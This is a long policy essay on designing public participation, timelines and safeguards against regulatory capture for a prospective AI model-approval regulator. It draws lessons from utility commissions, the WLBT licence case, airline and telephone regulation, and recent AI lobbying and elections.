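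Advocates now spend much of their time outside the hearing room. Those who spoke to Katz and Schneider (2023) described working groups, task forces, legislative hearings and press conferences as essential to their work. An advocate may get more done in a working group than in a trial, but a working group usually leaves no record that a court could review.

Most advocates get their funding from state budgets or a small fee on utility bills. California also requires utilities to pay the reasonable costs of private intervenors that its commission finds contributed substantially to a decision, and the utilities recover the money from customers. In 1978 Congress authorised an office to help the public take part in FERC's electricity cases, but FERC did not open it until 2021.

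A hearing on an AI model would need a similar office, with engineers who could read the developer's confidential test results. Deciding whom the office represents would be harder than in electricity cases, where nearly all customers want lower bills. The people a model affects include users who want it released soon, workers who fear for their jobs, and strangers who never use the model but bear the risk of an attack. Users can make their case through their purchases and the developer's lawyers, so Congress might sensibly assign the office to represent the strangers.

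### The viewers of WLBT

Broadcasting shows how much depends on who may become a party to a licence proceeding. According to a 1955 complaint, WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, cut off a network programme on race relations featuring a lawyer for the civil rights organisation NAACP, and put up a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble". Other complaints followed. In 1964 the station applied to the FCC for a normal three-year renewal of its licence.

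The United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination, asked the FCC to refuse to renew WLBT's licence. Two Black civil rights leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert Smith, joined the petition. Black residents made up almost 45 per cent of the station's main service area, and the petitioners had monitored a week of programmes to show how seldom and how disrespectfully WLBT presented them. The FCC would not let the petitioners become parties, because it recognised only objectors who would suffer economic loss or electrical interference. It renewed the licence without a hearing, but it took their evidence seriously enough to limit the renewal to one year and impose strict conditions.

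The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned both decisions in *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966). Judge Warren Burger, later the chief justice, observed that the FCC's test would admit a manufacturer that competed with a station's owner in selling appliances but exclude the station's viewers. The FCC had argued that it could protect viewers itself but conceded that it could not monitor thousands of stations. Burger held that the FCC must admit responsible representatives of the audience, such as churches, unions and civic associations, though it could limit their number. He doubted that a flood of objectors would follow, because taking part was expensive.

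The church group got its hearing, but the examiner was hostile. He made the viewers prove their case, although the law put the burden on the station, and he called their monitoring study "worthless". The FCC then granted a full three-year renewal. In its second *United Church of Christ* decision (1969), the D.C. Circuit found the record "beyond repair", cancelled the renewal and told the FCC to invite new applicants. Nobody else had asked to intervene in the meantime, so Burger's prediction held up in this case.

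By then more than five years had passed since WLBT applied, and two since the end of the licence period it had applied for. The station stayed on the air throughout because a broadcaster keeps its licence while a renewal is pending, so the delay harmed the viewers. If a developer needed approval before releasing a model, delay would harm the developer instead, and it would have far more reason than WLBT to want a short hearing.

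### Evidence that advocates and elections matter

Some economists expect elected regulators to favour consumers more than appointed ones do. When a governor appoints the commissioners, each voter has one vote to cover electricity prices, schools, taxes and crime. Few people will choose a governor over electricity prices, but the power company cares about little else, so a governor can please the company without losing many votes. When voters elect commissioners directly, regulation is the main issue in the race, and the parties have reason to run candidates who favour consumers. Besley and Coate made this argument in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (2003) and tested it by following regulatory outcomes in American states over time. They found that states with elected commissioners had policies more favourable to consumers.

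States seldom change how they choose commissioners, so the comparison is mostly between different states, which makes it hard to interpret. Later work on 49 states between 1970 and 1997 found that states with access to cheaper ways of generating power were more likely to elect regulators. Cheap power may therefore explain part of the gap in prices, though elected regulators were still associated with lower prices after a statistical correction for this. They were also less likely to pass changes in costs on to customers. That helps households when fuel prices jump, but a company that cannot recover its costs may put off maintenance.

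Another objection is that the theory assumes voters know what their commissioners do. Most people could not name one, and a commissioner whose work voters don't follow has little to fear from an election.

*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector*, by Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, examined rate reviews from 1980 to 2007. In states with a consumer advocate, commissions allowed shareholders a return 0.45 percentage points lower on average than in states without one, after accounting for other differences between states. This cut the average utility's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7 per cent. Households also paid less relative to other classes of customer, so some of their gain may have come at the expense of businesses.

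Utilities in those states also had fewer rate reviews, probably because they put off asking for increases. Holburn and Spiller's earlier paper, *Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions*, also found fewer reviews and lower returns in states with advocates and elected commissioners. Customers usually keep paying the old price when a review is postponed. But Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that companies also wait when the old price is generous to them, so fewer reviews don't always benefit customers.

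All of these studies measure prices and profits, which customers can see on their bills or advocates can find in company accounts. A safety regulator's successes, such as preventing an attack, are mostly invisible. An elected AI commissioner might win votes for cheap, early access to new models but get little credit for refusing to approve a dangerous one. The case for elected regulators is therefore much weaker for model approval than for price regulation.

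### Data centres and the commission elections

State utility commissions have no authority over AI models, but they already make decisions that affect AI developers. Data centres need enormous amounts of electricity, and the commissions regulate most of the companies that supply it. *The Hidden Regulators*, by NYU's Center on Technology Policy, draws on interviews in twelve states and identifies five powers the commissions have over data centres: making rules, setting rates, granting permits, planning the power system and advising other officials. Setting rates, for example, determines how much data centres and households each pay towards a new power line. Scott Babwah Brennen, a co-author, called the commissions "important, if indirect, regulators of AI" in Pluribus News' *Public utility commissions under microscope as proxy AI regulators*.

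Their hearings are often open to the public, but the NYU researchers found them hidden behind clunky websites, obscure case names and arcane rules. The hearings also cover only part of what worries people about AI. A commission can ask whether the grid can support a data centre and who will pay, but it has no reason to ask what model the owner intends to train there. It would treat a data centre that stores video in much the same way.

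Georgia voters became aware of their utility commission through their bills, after its five Republican members approved six rate increases in three years that added $43 a month for the average household. On 4 November 2025 two Democrats, Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson, defeated Republican incumbents with nearly 63 per cent of the vote each. They were the first Democrats to win a statewide election for state office since 2006 (Amy, 2025, *Democrats win big over GOP incumbents in 2 statewide Georgia utility regulator races*). Turnout was about 30 per cent of that in the previous presidential election. Republicans blamed their losses on an off-year ballot that drew Democrats to city elections.

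In December, before the election winners took their seats, the commission's five Republicans voted unanimously to let Georgia Power add 10 gigawatts of capacity, most of it gas-fired, according to Grist's *Georgia’s PSC elections have become a referendum on energy prices*. Advocates later asked the commission to reconsider some of it, arguing that the plan exceeded the company's own forecast of demand.

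Both sides spent heavily on the next contest. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (2026) reports more than $5 million in outside spending, including over $3 million from pro-industry groups for the Republican Josh Tolbert. He lost to Shelia Edwards, and Hubbard won a full six-year term, giving the Democrats a three-to-two majority from 1 January 2027. The commission is not due to review Georgia Power's rates and profits until 2028, so people who voted against high bills in 2025 may wait three years for a new rate case.

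Georgia's experience partly supports Besley and Coate's theory, since voters punished commissioners once bills had risen enough to attract attention. The 2026 result is harder to interpret because Democrats did well in many other races that day, so party loyalty may have mattered as much as electricity.

Republicans won ten of the fifteen seats in the nine states that elected utility commissioners in November 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *How the Blue Wave Hit Utility Commissions*. In Arizona, two Democrats, Clara Pratte and Jonathon Hill, ended all-Republican control of the commission. Both support a moratorium on data centres, but Hill conceded that the commission "might not be able to implement a pause" (Lange 2026, *Democrats Just Regained a Say in Arizona's Power Bills*).

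Regulated companies can spend money on these races too. Louisiana is one of six states that let them donate directly to commission candidates. Stephanie Hilferty, a Republican, won there after accepting substantial donations from companies and executives connected to utilities she will now regulate. Arizona's candidates all took public funding, which bars large donations. Outside groups still spent over $1.8 million, most of it for the Democrats, according to KJZZ's *Outside groups spend nearly $2 million on race to elect Arizona utility regulators* (2026). The state's largest regulated electricity company gave $255,000 that year to a Republican group that funded a smaller group backing the incumbent.

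A legislature can also take the decision away from voters. In April 2026 Alabama enlarged its commission from three elected members to seven, let the governor appoint the new ones, and created a state energy secretary to set the commission's agenda. Grist describes this as an attempt to protect the commission's Republicans from voters. Both incumbents on the ballot still lost their party's primary.

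Customers of a publicly owned utility can vote on its managers directly. At Arizona's Salt River Project, the country's largest public power utility, supporters of renewable energy gained two board seats in April, giving them an eight-to-six majority. But rivals backed by construction firms and data centre developers kept the presidency and vice-presidency, positions that control what the board votes on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Renewable energy advocates make gains in fight over future of big Arizona power utility* (2026).

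### Ten months in AI development

Official timetables show how long careful decisions usually take. New York and Illinois give their commissions up to eleven months for a rate case. The FDA takes sixty days to accept an application for a drug with a new active ingredient, then aims to decide within ten months, or six if the drug has priority. The NRC took almost four years to grant the Vogtle licence, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within eighteen months.

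AI moves much faster. The median model to lead Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many test results, stays at the top for about seven weeks, less time than a single sixty-day comment period. The length of the software tasks that the best models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has recently doubled about every four months, according to 2026 estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute.

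If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) during a proceeding that lasts *m* months. For a ten-month case and a four-month doubling time, the factor is 2^(10/4), or about 5.7. If the best model could do two days of skilled work when the case opened, the best model would be able to do more than eleven days of such work by the time it closed.

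| Proceeding | Time allowed | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority drug review | 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Standard drug review | 10 months | 5.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Rate case in New York or Illinois | 11 months | 6.7 times | 3.0 times |
| New reactor, under the 2025 order | 18 months | 22.6 times | 5.9 times |

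The last column uses roughly the pace that the research organisation METR measured between 2019 and 2025. The forecast becomes less reliable over longer periods, and METR says it cannot reliably measure the newest models with its present tasks. For a case as long as Vogtle's, the formula gives more than 3,000-fold growth, which no data can support.

The delay matters more for some decisions than others. An operator licence depends on a company's managers, finances and security, which change slowly enough that a ten-month hearing is not too slow. A rule that lists dangerous capabilities could be out of date by the time the agency publishes it. A developer that waited ten months for approval of one model could expect rivals to overtake it about six times if they were free to release theirs.

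That last estimate assumes that the rest of the industry keeps working during the wait. If every developer needed approval, waiting would slow them all, and the doubling time would probably lengthen. Supporters of a pause would welcome that. But developers outside the regulator's jurisdiction would keep going, and regulated companies would continue their internal work unless training and internal use also required approval.

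### Setting the conditions in advance

A regulator can hold one full hearing on the conditions that every model must meet, then let any developer that meets them proceed without a separate hearing. American water pollution law uses general permits of this kind. The agency takes comments on one set of terms, and thousands of construction sites can then operate under them for up to five years. Electricity regulation has a similar tool in formula rates, which regularly adjust a company's prices by preset standards, and several Arizona utilities want them. The Arizona Daily Star's *Democrats lead in race for 2 seats on Arizona Corporation Commission* reports that supporters said formula rates would prevent sudden large increases, while opponents feared that each increase would get less scrutiny.

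For AI, the conditions might include security requirements and maximum scores on tests of hacking and biological assistance. The public would still have a say over them but would lose the chance to argue that a particular model is dangerous in a way the conditions don't cover. Because models are changing so quickly, the conditions will leave some dangers out. Congress could limit the damage by making the conditions expire every year and by letting an advocate petition for a full hearing on a particular model before its release.

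### Provisional approval

The FCC approved WLBT provisionally, with a one-year licence. It reasoned that Jackson needed a well-run station at once and that strict conditions would make WLBT into one. Burger compared this to choosing a wolf to guard sheep because no one else was available, and hoping it would reform. In 1967 the same court also stopped the FCC from giving an applicant a temporary permit while a hearing was pending, because there was no emergency.

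Provisional approval is more common in medicine. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious illnesses on early evidence, on condition that the company completes further trials. It approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in this way in 2011. A larger trial found in 2019 that the drug did not work, but the manufacturer contested its removal, and the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023.

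A developer with provisional approval might serve a limited number of customers while the hearing went on. The public would lose its chance to be heard before service began, and customers who had built products on the model would testify for keeping it. This could work for a model that the developer runs on its own computers and can switch off, but not for an open release.

### Deadlines and what happens when they pass

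A law that sets a deadline for a regulator's decision also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. If applications are then approved by default, as they were for new drugs before 1962, objectors can lose without getting an answer, and they may also lose the chance to appeal. Under the Federal Power Act, price changes that a company files with FERC can take effect after sixty days unless FERC intervenes. In 2014 its commissioners split two to two over an auction that raised payments to New England power plants, and the higher payments took effect automatically. The consumer group Public Citizen and the state of Connecticut went to court, but in 2016 the D.C. Circuit ruled that it could not hear their case because the deadlock had produced no order to review. Congress changed the law in 2018 to allow appeals in such cases.

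If a regulator's silence counts as refusal, no model can be released without a decision. Objectors then have a reason to drag out the case, and an official can block a model by doing nothing. A developer would need a quick way to get a court to order a decision.

Whichever default applies, a short deadline leaves the public little time to prepare. The voluntary federal review lasts thirty days. In that time an intervenor could hardly get documents, hire an expert and have the expert test the model, while the developer would have known its model for months. Congress could narrow the gap by requiring developers to notify the advocate's office when they begin a large training run. The office could then prepare during training, so that a short formal hearing could still be substantive.

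### Inspectors on site

The NRC's resident inspectors learn about problems at a nuclear plant without waiting for an application. Inspectors inside an AI laboratory could watch training runs and internal use, which public hearings examine late or not at all. The inspectors could also shorten the review before release, because the regulator would already know the model.

Of the four methods, this one gives outsiders the least access. The inspector makes daily judgments, including decisions that something is not worth reporting, without public notice, comment or opposing witnesses. The NRC makes up for some of this by publishing inspection reports and letting anyone petition it to act against a plant. It rarely grants everything a petitioner asks for, and courts generally won't review a refusal. AI developers would probably resist the publication of such reports, since details of how they train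 their models would interest competitors and foreign governments as much as the public. A consumer advocate with a security clearance could read the full reports and ask for a public hearing on anything serious.

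## Regulatory capture and protection of incumbent developers

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator acts for the industry it regulates rather than for the public. Inspectors who spend years beside a company's engineers may come to see problems the way the engineers do, so the NRC lets a resident inspector stay at one nuclear plant for no more than seven years. A separate danger is entrenchment, in which rules protect existing firms by making it harder for new ones to enter the market. Captured regulators may write such rules on purpose, but regulators acting in good faith may also write them by mistake.

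### How an industry wins over its regulator

George Stigler, who had studied electricity prices with Claire Friedland, published a general theory in 1971 that claimed regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers have associated the article with the phrase ever since.

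He argues that companies have a stronger motive than their customers to influence regulation. Suppose a rule lets five AI developers collect an extra $10 a year from each of 100 million customers and they split the money equally. A customer has little reason to spend an afternoon writing to a regulator over $10, but each developer gains $200 million a year and can afford a permanent staff to defend the rule.

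Sam Peltzman refined the theory in 1976. In his model, a regulator who wants political support sets a price *p*. Support, *M*, falls as the price rises and grows with the industry's profit, *π*. The regulator stops raising the price when

−∂*M*/∂*p* = (∂*M*/∂*π*) × (d*π*/d*p*)

The left side is the support that a slightly higher price loses among customers, and the right side is the support that the extra profit gains from the industry. At the price a monopolist would choose, a small further rise brings in no more profit, so the right side is zero while customers still object. The regulator therefore sets a price below the monopoly price and usually above the competitive one. Customers keep some influence in this model, and more when they pay attention, as Georgia's voters did after six increases in their electricity bills.

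Regulators also depend on industry for facts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources, as in AI. Officials who recognise their ignorance turn to the companies for expertise, and those companies have a stake in the advice they give.

Regulatory capture can also happen when people move between regulators and the firms they regulate. In January 2011 the FCC commissioner Meredith Baker voted to let the cable company Comcast buy NBC Universal. Four months later she announced that she was leaving to work for Comcast. She said she and Comcast had discussed the job only after the vote.

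### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, include Baker's move among recent scandals in which capture is plausible but unproven. They complain that scholars and journalists often treat a motive as proof. Under their definition, capture consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who claims that it has happened should therefore:

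1. offer an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the move.

Scholars usually neglect the third step. For decades they quoted an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney, soon to be attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because it "is, or can be made, of great use to the railroads". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is one interested man's prediction, not evidence of what the commission did.

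They also distinguish capture by degree, calling it strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regime, and weak if the public still gains from the regulation but less than it should. They add a type that Stigler largely ignored, "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. An AI company might prefer corrosive capture to any barrier against rivals.

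The public interest is the hardest of the three to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works for established agencies but helps little with AI, because Congress has not yet said what it wants from developers.

### Airlines, telephones and nuclear plants

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. GAO's *Deregulation*, a report by Congress's audit office, counts 79 applications over forty years to start a trunk airline, one flying mainly between major cities. The CAB approved none of them, and mergers cut the original sixteen trunk airlines to ten by 1974. Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* starts its count of 79 in 1950, so the total since 1938 may be higher.

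Airlines that flew within a single state, such as Southwest in Texas, were outside the control of the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) and charged about half as much for similar trips as the airlines it regulated. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that regulation let the protected airlines charge as much as 50 to 100 per cent more than they could have without it.

There is less evidence that the airlines caused this. The Cato Institute quotes an airline executive who asked Congress in 1938 for protection from "destructive competition". But Congress had its own reasons to limit competition, because many airlines were close to bankruptcy and a series of fatal crashes had persuaded it that safety depended on sound finances. Carpenter and Moss consider the CAB the American case closest to meeting their standard, but they say evidence of industry action is hard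 to find even there.

Protecting an industry from competition can harm its customers without making the industry rich. Alfred Kahn, who chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977 and 1978, recalls in *Is it Time to Re-regulate the Airline Industry?* that the board once refused for almost six years to hear any application for new routes. Yet in the first half of the 1970s the trunk airlines earned only about 3 per cent a year on shareholders' equity. They could not compete on price, so they competed by flying often with half-empty aircraft, which raised their costs.

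AT&T slowed a competitor without controlling the regulator, the FCC. At the end of 1963, a small company, MCI, asked the FCC for permission to build a microwave radio link between Chicago and St Louis and lease private lines on it to businesses. AT&T and other carriers objected that MCI would take the most profitable traffic. The FCC approved the link by four votes to three in August 1969, and MCI opened it in January 1972, eight years after applying.

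In 1975, after AT&T complained, the FCC ordered MCI to stop selling a service that let customers dial ordinary long-distance calls. A federal appeals court overturned the order two years later. In 1980 a jury found that AT&T had illegally obstructed MCI and awarded $600 million, which the law tripled. An appeals court set that sum aside, and in 1985 a second jury awarded about $38 million before tripling. Because the FCC had sided with each company at different times, the case is weak evidence of capture, but it is much better evidence that an established firm can use its right to a hearing to obstruct a competitor.

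In the most recent case, a criminal one, Ohio's legislature passed House Bill 6 in 2019, a $1 billion bailout for two nuclear plants linked to the power company FirstEnergy. *Jury can't reach verdict in corruption trial of 2 ex-FirstEnergy executives* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that FirstEnergy admitted in 2021 to funding a $60 million scheme in which Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House, got allies elected, passed the bill and used dirty tricks to defend it against a citizens' referendum. FirstEnergy agreed to pay $230 million, and Householder is serving twenty years. Ohio repealed the nuclear subsidy in 2021, before customers had started paying it.

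On 2 January 2019 two FirstEnergy executives, Chuck Jones and Michael Dowling, had the company pay $4,333,333 to a business owned by Sam Randazzo. Five weeks later the governor made Randazzo head of the commission that regulates FirstEnergy (Signal Cleveland's *Jury weighs fate of ex-FirstEnergy execs*). Prosecutors call the payment a bribe, but the allegation remains unproven. The executives deny it, and their lawyers argue that the money settled a dispute with Randazzo's clients and that he stole it. Randazzo pleaded not guilty and died in 2024. The executives' trial ended in March 2026 without a verdict, and in June a grand jury indicted them again, on a combined 22 counts (WVXU's *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial* (2026)).

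The company admitted to deliberate action to obtain the bailout law, which the airline case lacks. Whether it also acted deliberately to influence the commission depends on what the executives intended by one payment, and a jury that deliberated for more than eight days could not agree on their intent.

### When a rule merely suits the company

A subsidy for nuclear plants is not by itself evidence of regulatory capture. In 2016 New York's utility commission approved subsidies for three such plants after a public proceeding, because they generate electricity without carbon emissions. The owners gained hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Opponents argued against the plan before the commission, then sued and lost. Whatever the merits of the policy, the commission gave a public reason that critics could test.

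Samuel Insull's campaign for state commissions was similar. He openly asked for a protected monopoly and offered to accept price control in return, so legislators could see both halves of the exchange. Such a bargain can still be bad, and a legislature may misjudge its value, but the company has not diverted the regulator from its purpose.

Stigler would have rejected the distinction, since he held that analysts should deduce a law's true purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, pointed out that anyone who uses this method will find a winner, because every regulation shifts income from someone to someone else.

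Accusations of regulatory capture can also serve the accuser's interests. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* (2022) looked at 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents and found that groups involved in the same decision often disagreed about whether industry had captured it, even when they defined capture the same way. Groups that had lost were more likely to think capture had occurred. This is a reason to treat such accusations with caution in AI policy, where nearly every participant has accused someone else of capture.

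A clause in Anthropic's October draft that would let only the Commerce Department seek to suspend a model is a useful test for capture. It would protect Anthropic from a repeat of June's export controls, but also protect other developers and their customers. Legislators could defend adopting the clause after hearing the objections, but leaving it in because nobody else had written a bill would be closer to capture.

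### How AI companies influence policy

The best study of the channels of influence on AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, from early 2024, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. They held 17 interviews with policy experts in government, universities and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and approached nobody who worked at a company developing general-purpose AI. They gave each interviewee a table of possible methods of influence and asked which mattered most at the time.

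| Method | What it means | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and measures policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Paying for research and promoting congenial researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Trading on technical or social prestige | 7 |
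| Media capture | Shaping coverage through sponsorship and contacts | 7 |

Interviewees said a developer can set the agenda by publishing its own safety policy, which officials may then adopt as the model for a law. Companies also steered debate towards technical detail, where they know most, and told policymakers that regulation would help China win an AI race. Interviewees also mentioned an aide to the Senate majority leader who went to work for Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at the senator's first AI forum.

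Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They feared corrosive capture, which results in weak regulation or none at all. Only three raised the possibility that companies would use rules to keep competitors out. One of the three thought developers had not yet earned enough from their products to care about such barriers, but that reason is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares. The group was small, and the interviews took place before the United States had any AI law of this kind to enforce, so the counts show which concerns were most common but do not measure companies' influence.

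Birhane, Angius and colleagues reach a harsher verdict in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They found that the industry's most common arguments presented rules as red tape that stifles innovation, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. They also count "elusion of law" as capture, meaning violations and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Carpenter and Moss's standard would exclude much of that. Under their standard, a company that breaks a privacy law has harmed the public, but it has captured the regulator only if the regulator then changes its policy at the company's urging.

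### Money in the 2026 elections

Lobbying disclosures cover only part of what AI companies spend on politics. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders write in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (2026) that AI companies and their supporters spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2026 campaigns. Their total is imprecise and appears to include Elon Musk's donations, which have many aims besides AI.

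AI industry donors have backed opposing sides on AI safety laws. Leading the Future, the fund that Greg Brockman supports, chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, as its first target. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour such laws. Stigler's theory treats an industry as having a single interest, but the AI industry has at least two on this subject.

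The money did not decide the results either. Schneier and Sanders name four Democrats, in Ohio, Texas, Maine and Michigan, who won Senate seats after campaigning against favours for technology billionaires. They cite an October survey in which 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans wanted stricter AI regulation. Under Peltzman's model, the public should get a better outcome when this many people care. But voters can only punish what they know about, and campaign advertisements rarely mention the details that matter most to companies, such as the definition of a covered model.

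### The dispute over developers' own bills

Critics suspect that the bills OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed are designed to create a weak regulator. The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik compares them with the cryptocurrency industry's campaign of 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried asked Congress to put the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in charge of digital assets. The commission was underfunded and overworked, while the alternative, the SEC, was well funded and sceptical of cryptocurrency. OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI the main federal overseer of AI. Hiltzik warns that CAISI could end up serving the industry, because almost every AI company belongs to a consortium on AI standards run by its parent agency. Consortium membership is weak evidence of control, but his concern about companies choosing their own regulator is sound.

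In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" to burden start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported California's frontier AI law, which exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties, and that start-ups were among his company's most important customers.

The companies generally reply that the rules they are asking for would bind them as well. On 30 November 2026 Amodei again asked Congress to regulate every frontier developer, and pointed to rules that Anthropic had already adopted voluntarily. He said he founded the company to reduce the risk from everyone's models, including competitors'. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

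His reply has some force, because a company that takes costly precautions has a legitimate reason to want its rivals to take them too, and the public gains if they do. But a former congressional staff member interviewed for the 2024 study suggested that large companies may want the law to copy their existing practices, so that they spend nothing extra while competitors have to catch up. Either motive would lead a company to support a bill, so its support is weak evidence of whether the bill is good.

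Legislators can check a proposal without knowing the sponsoring company's motive by asking whether the company would have to change anything it does now and whether a smaller competitor could comply. They can also get an alternative proposal from somebody with no stake in the result. Khan would start with mandatory testing, the break-up of the largest AI companies and independent supervision, a combination no large developer has proposed.

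### What a fixed cost does to small developers

An AI law can burden small developers more than large ones even if no official favours the large ones. If compliance cost every developer $30 million a year for security staff, outside evaluators and lawyers, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of $30 billion and all of it at a company with revenue of $30 million.

Thresholds affect which developers must pay to comply with a rule. The table applies three possible rules to four invented developers. The first covers companies with revenue above $500 million, the second covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the third covers only companies that meet both tests.

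| Developer | Revenue | Largest training run | Cost as share of revenue | Revenue rule | Computing rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $30 billion | 10²⁷ | 0.1% | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Software company | $600 million | 10²⁵ | 5% | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Well-funded newcomer | $30 million | 3 × 10²⁶ | 100% | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Small developer | $30 million | 10²⁴ | 100% | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

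The revenue rule burdens a software company whose models are far from the frontier and misses the newcomer, which may have built something dangerous. The computing rule exempts the software company and covers the newcomer, but the newcomer's $30 million compliance bill equals its whole revenue. The bill is small relative to the cost of training. If the newcomer's investors paid $400 million for the training run, compliance adds 7.5 per cent. One interviewee in the 2024 study said that regulatory barriers hardly matter beside billion-dollar training runs. The combined rule harms competition least but leaves the newcomer unsupervised.

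A threshold also creates a sudden jump in costs. Suppose a company keeps 25 cents of each extra dollar it earns. Once its revenue passes $500 million, it must spend $30 million on compliance, so it is worse off than before until its revenue reaches $620 million. It might stop growing or split in two. Similarly, in France, where many labour rules begin at fifty employees, the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. Congress could reduce the jump by phasing in the duties over several years or by refunding part of the cost to companies that have just crossed the threshold.

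Delays in approval can keep newcomers out more effectively than paperwork. If approval takes three months, a large developer can keep selling its older models while it waits, but a newcomer with one model and running costs of $20 million a month spends $60 million before its first sale, twice the annual cost of compliance. If a licensing law lets established developers object to a newcomer's application, as AT&T objected to MCI's, the wait could last years.

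### Licences, concentration and open models

Opponents of licensing argue that it would hand control of a powerful technology to the few companies able to get a licence. Jeremy Howard, a developer of open-source AI software, made this case in a 2023 essay, arguing that widespread access to AI would protect the public better than a few licensed companies and their regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that groups other than AI companies might also capture a central regulator. Schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies stand to lose business to AI and could press for restrictions. A lawyers' association might, for instance, call a model unsafe because it drafts wills. The paper concedes that large technology firms have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

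The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't monitor its use, switch it off or stop people from removing its safeguards. A licence that made the developer responsible for all three would amount to a ban on open release. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open models, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. Today's models are far more capable, so that conclusion may be out of date, but the agency's approach of comparing an open model with what people can already obtain elsewhere would still work.

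Supporters of regulation reply that a law aimed at frontier developers would cover few companies. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act might contain fewer than ten. Narechania and Sitaraman also argue that the AI industry became concentrated without any licensing. In their view, waiting gives companies time to entrench their economic and political power, which makes weak regulation, or no regulation, more likely.

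The reply that concentration came first is stronger for chips and cloud computing than for models, which a licence would cover and where competition has been livelier. It does not show that a licence would preserve competition among model developers. A fixed computing threshold may also cover more developers as computing gets cheaper, eventually including a university.

The CAB could refuse a new airline because it might take business from an existing one. An AI law could guard against similar refusals by forbidding the regulator to consider a new developer's effect on its competitors, and by letting those competitors submit evidence about safety but not about their own lost sales. The law could also leave the number of licences unlimited. New York long capped its taxi licences, and by 2014 owners were selling them for about a million dollars each, which gave them a strong reason to resist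 newcomers.

### Remedies and their record

Thresholds are the usual remedy for entrenchment, but companies can lobby to change them. In 2010 Congress required stricter supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked senators in 2015 to raise the figure, and in 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion for most purposes. His bank failed in March 2023 with assets of about $209 billion. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that the looser rules had impeded supervision. Under the FRONTIER Act the under secretary could apparently only raise the thresholds, so lobbying could only loosen the law. Congress could let the official raise or lower them and require published evidence for each change.

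A regulator that depends on companies for money may hesitate to offend them. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, relied on fees from them, and a bank could choose a different regulator. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the office in 2007, shortly before the housing crash, and Congress abolished it in 2010. Drug companies also pay fees to the FDA but cannot choose another regulator. Since 1992, these fees have paid for more reviewers and faster decisions. They came with review deadlines that the agency negotiates with the industry every few years, and Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Funding from general taxation avoids that negotiation, but the industry can lobby to cut it. A levy fixed by statute and paid to a single regulator would probably work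 best for AI, and might for the private verifiers too.

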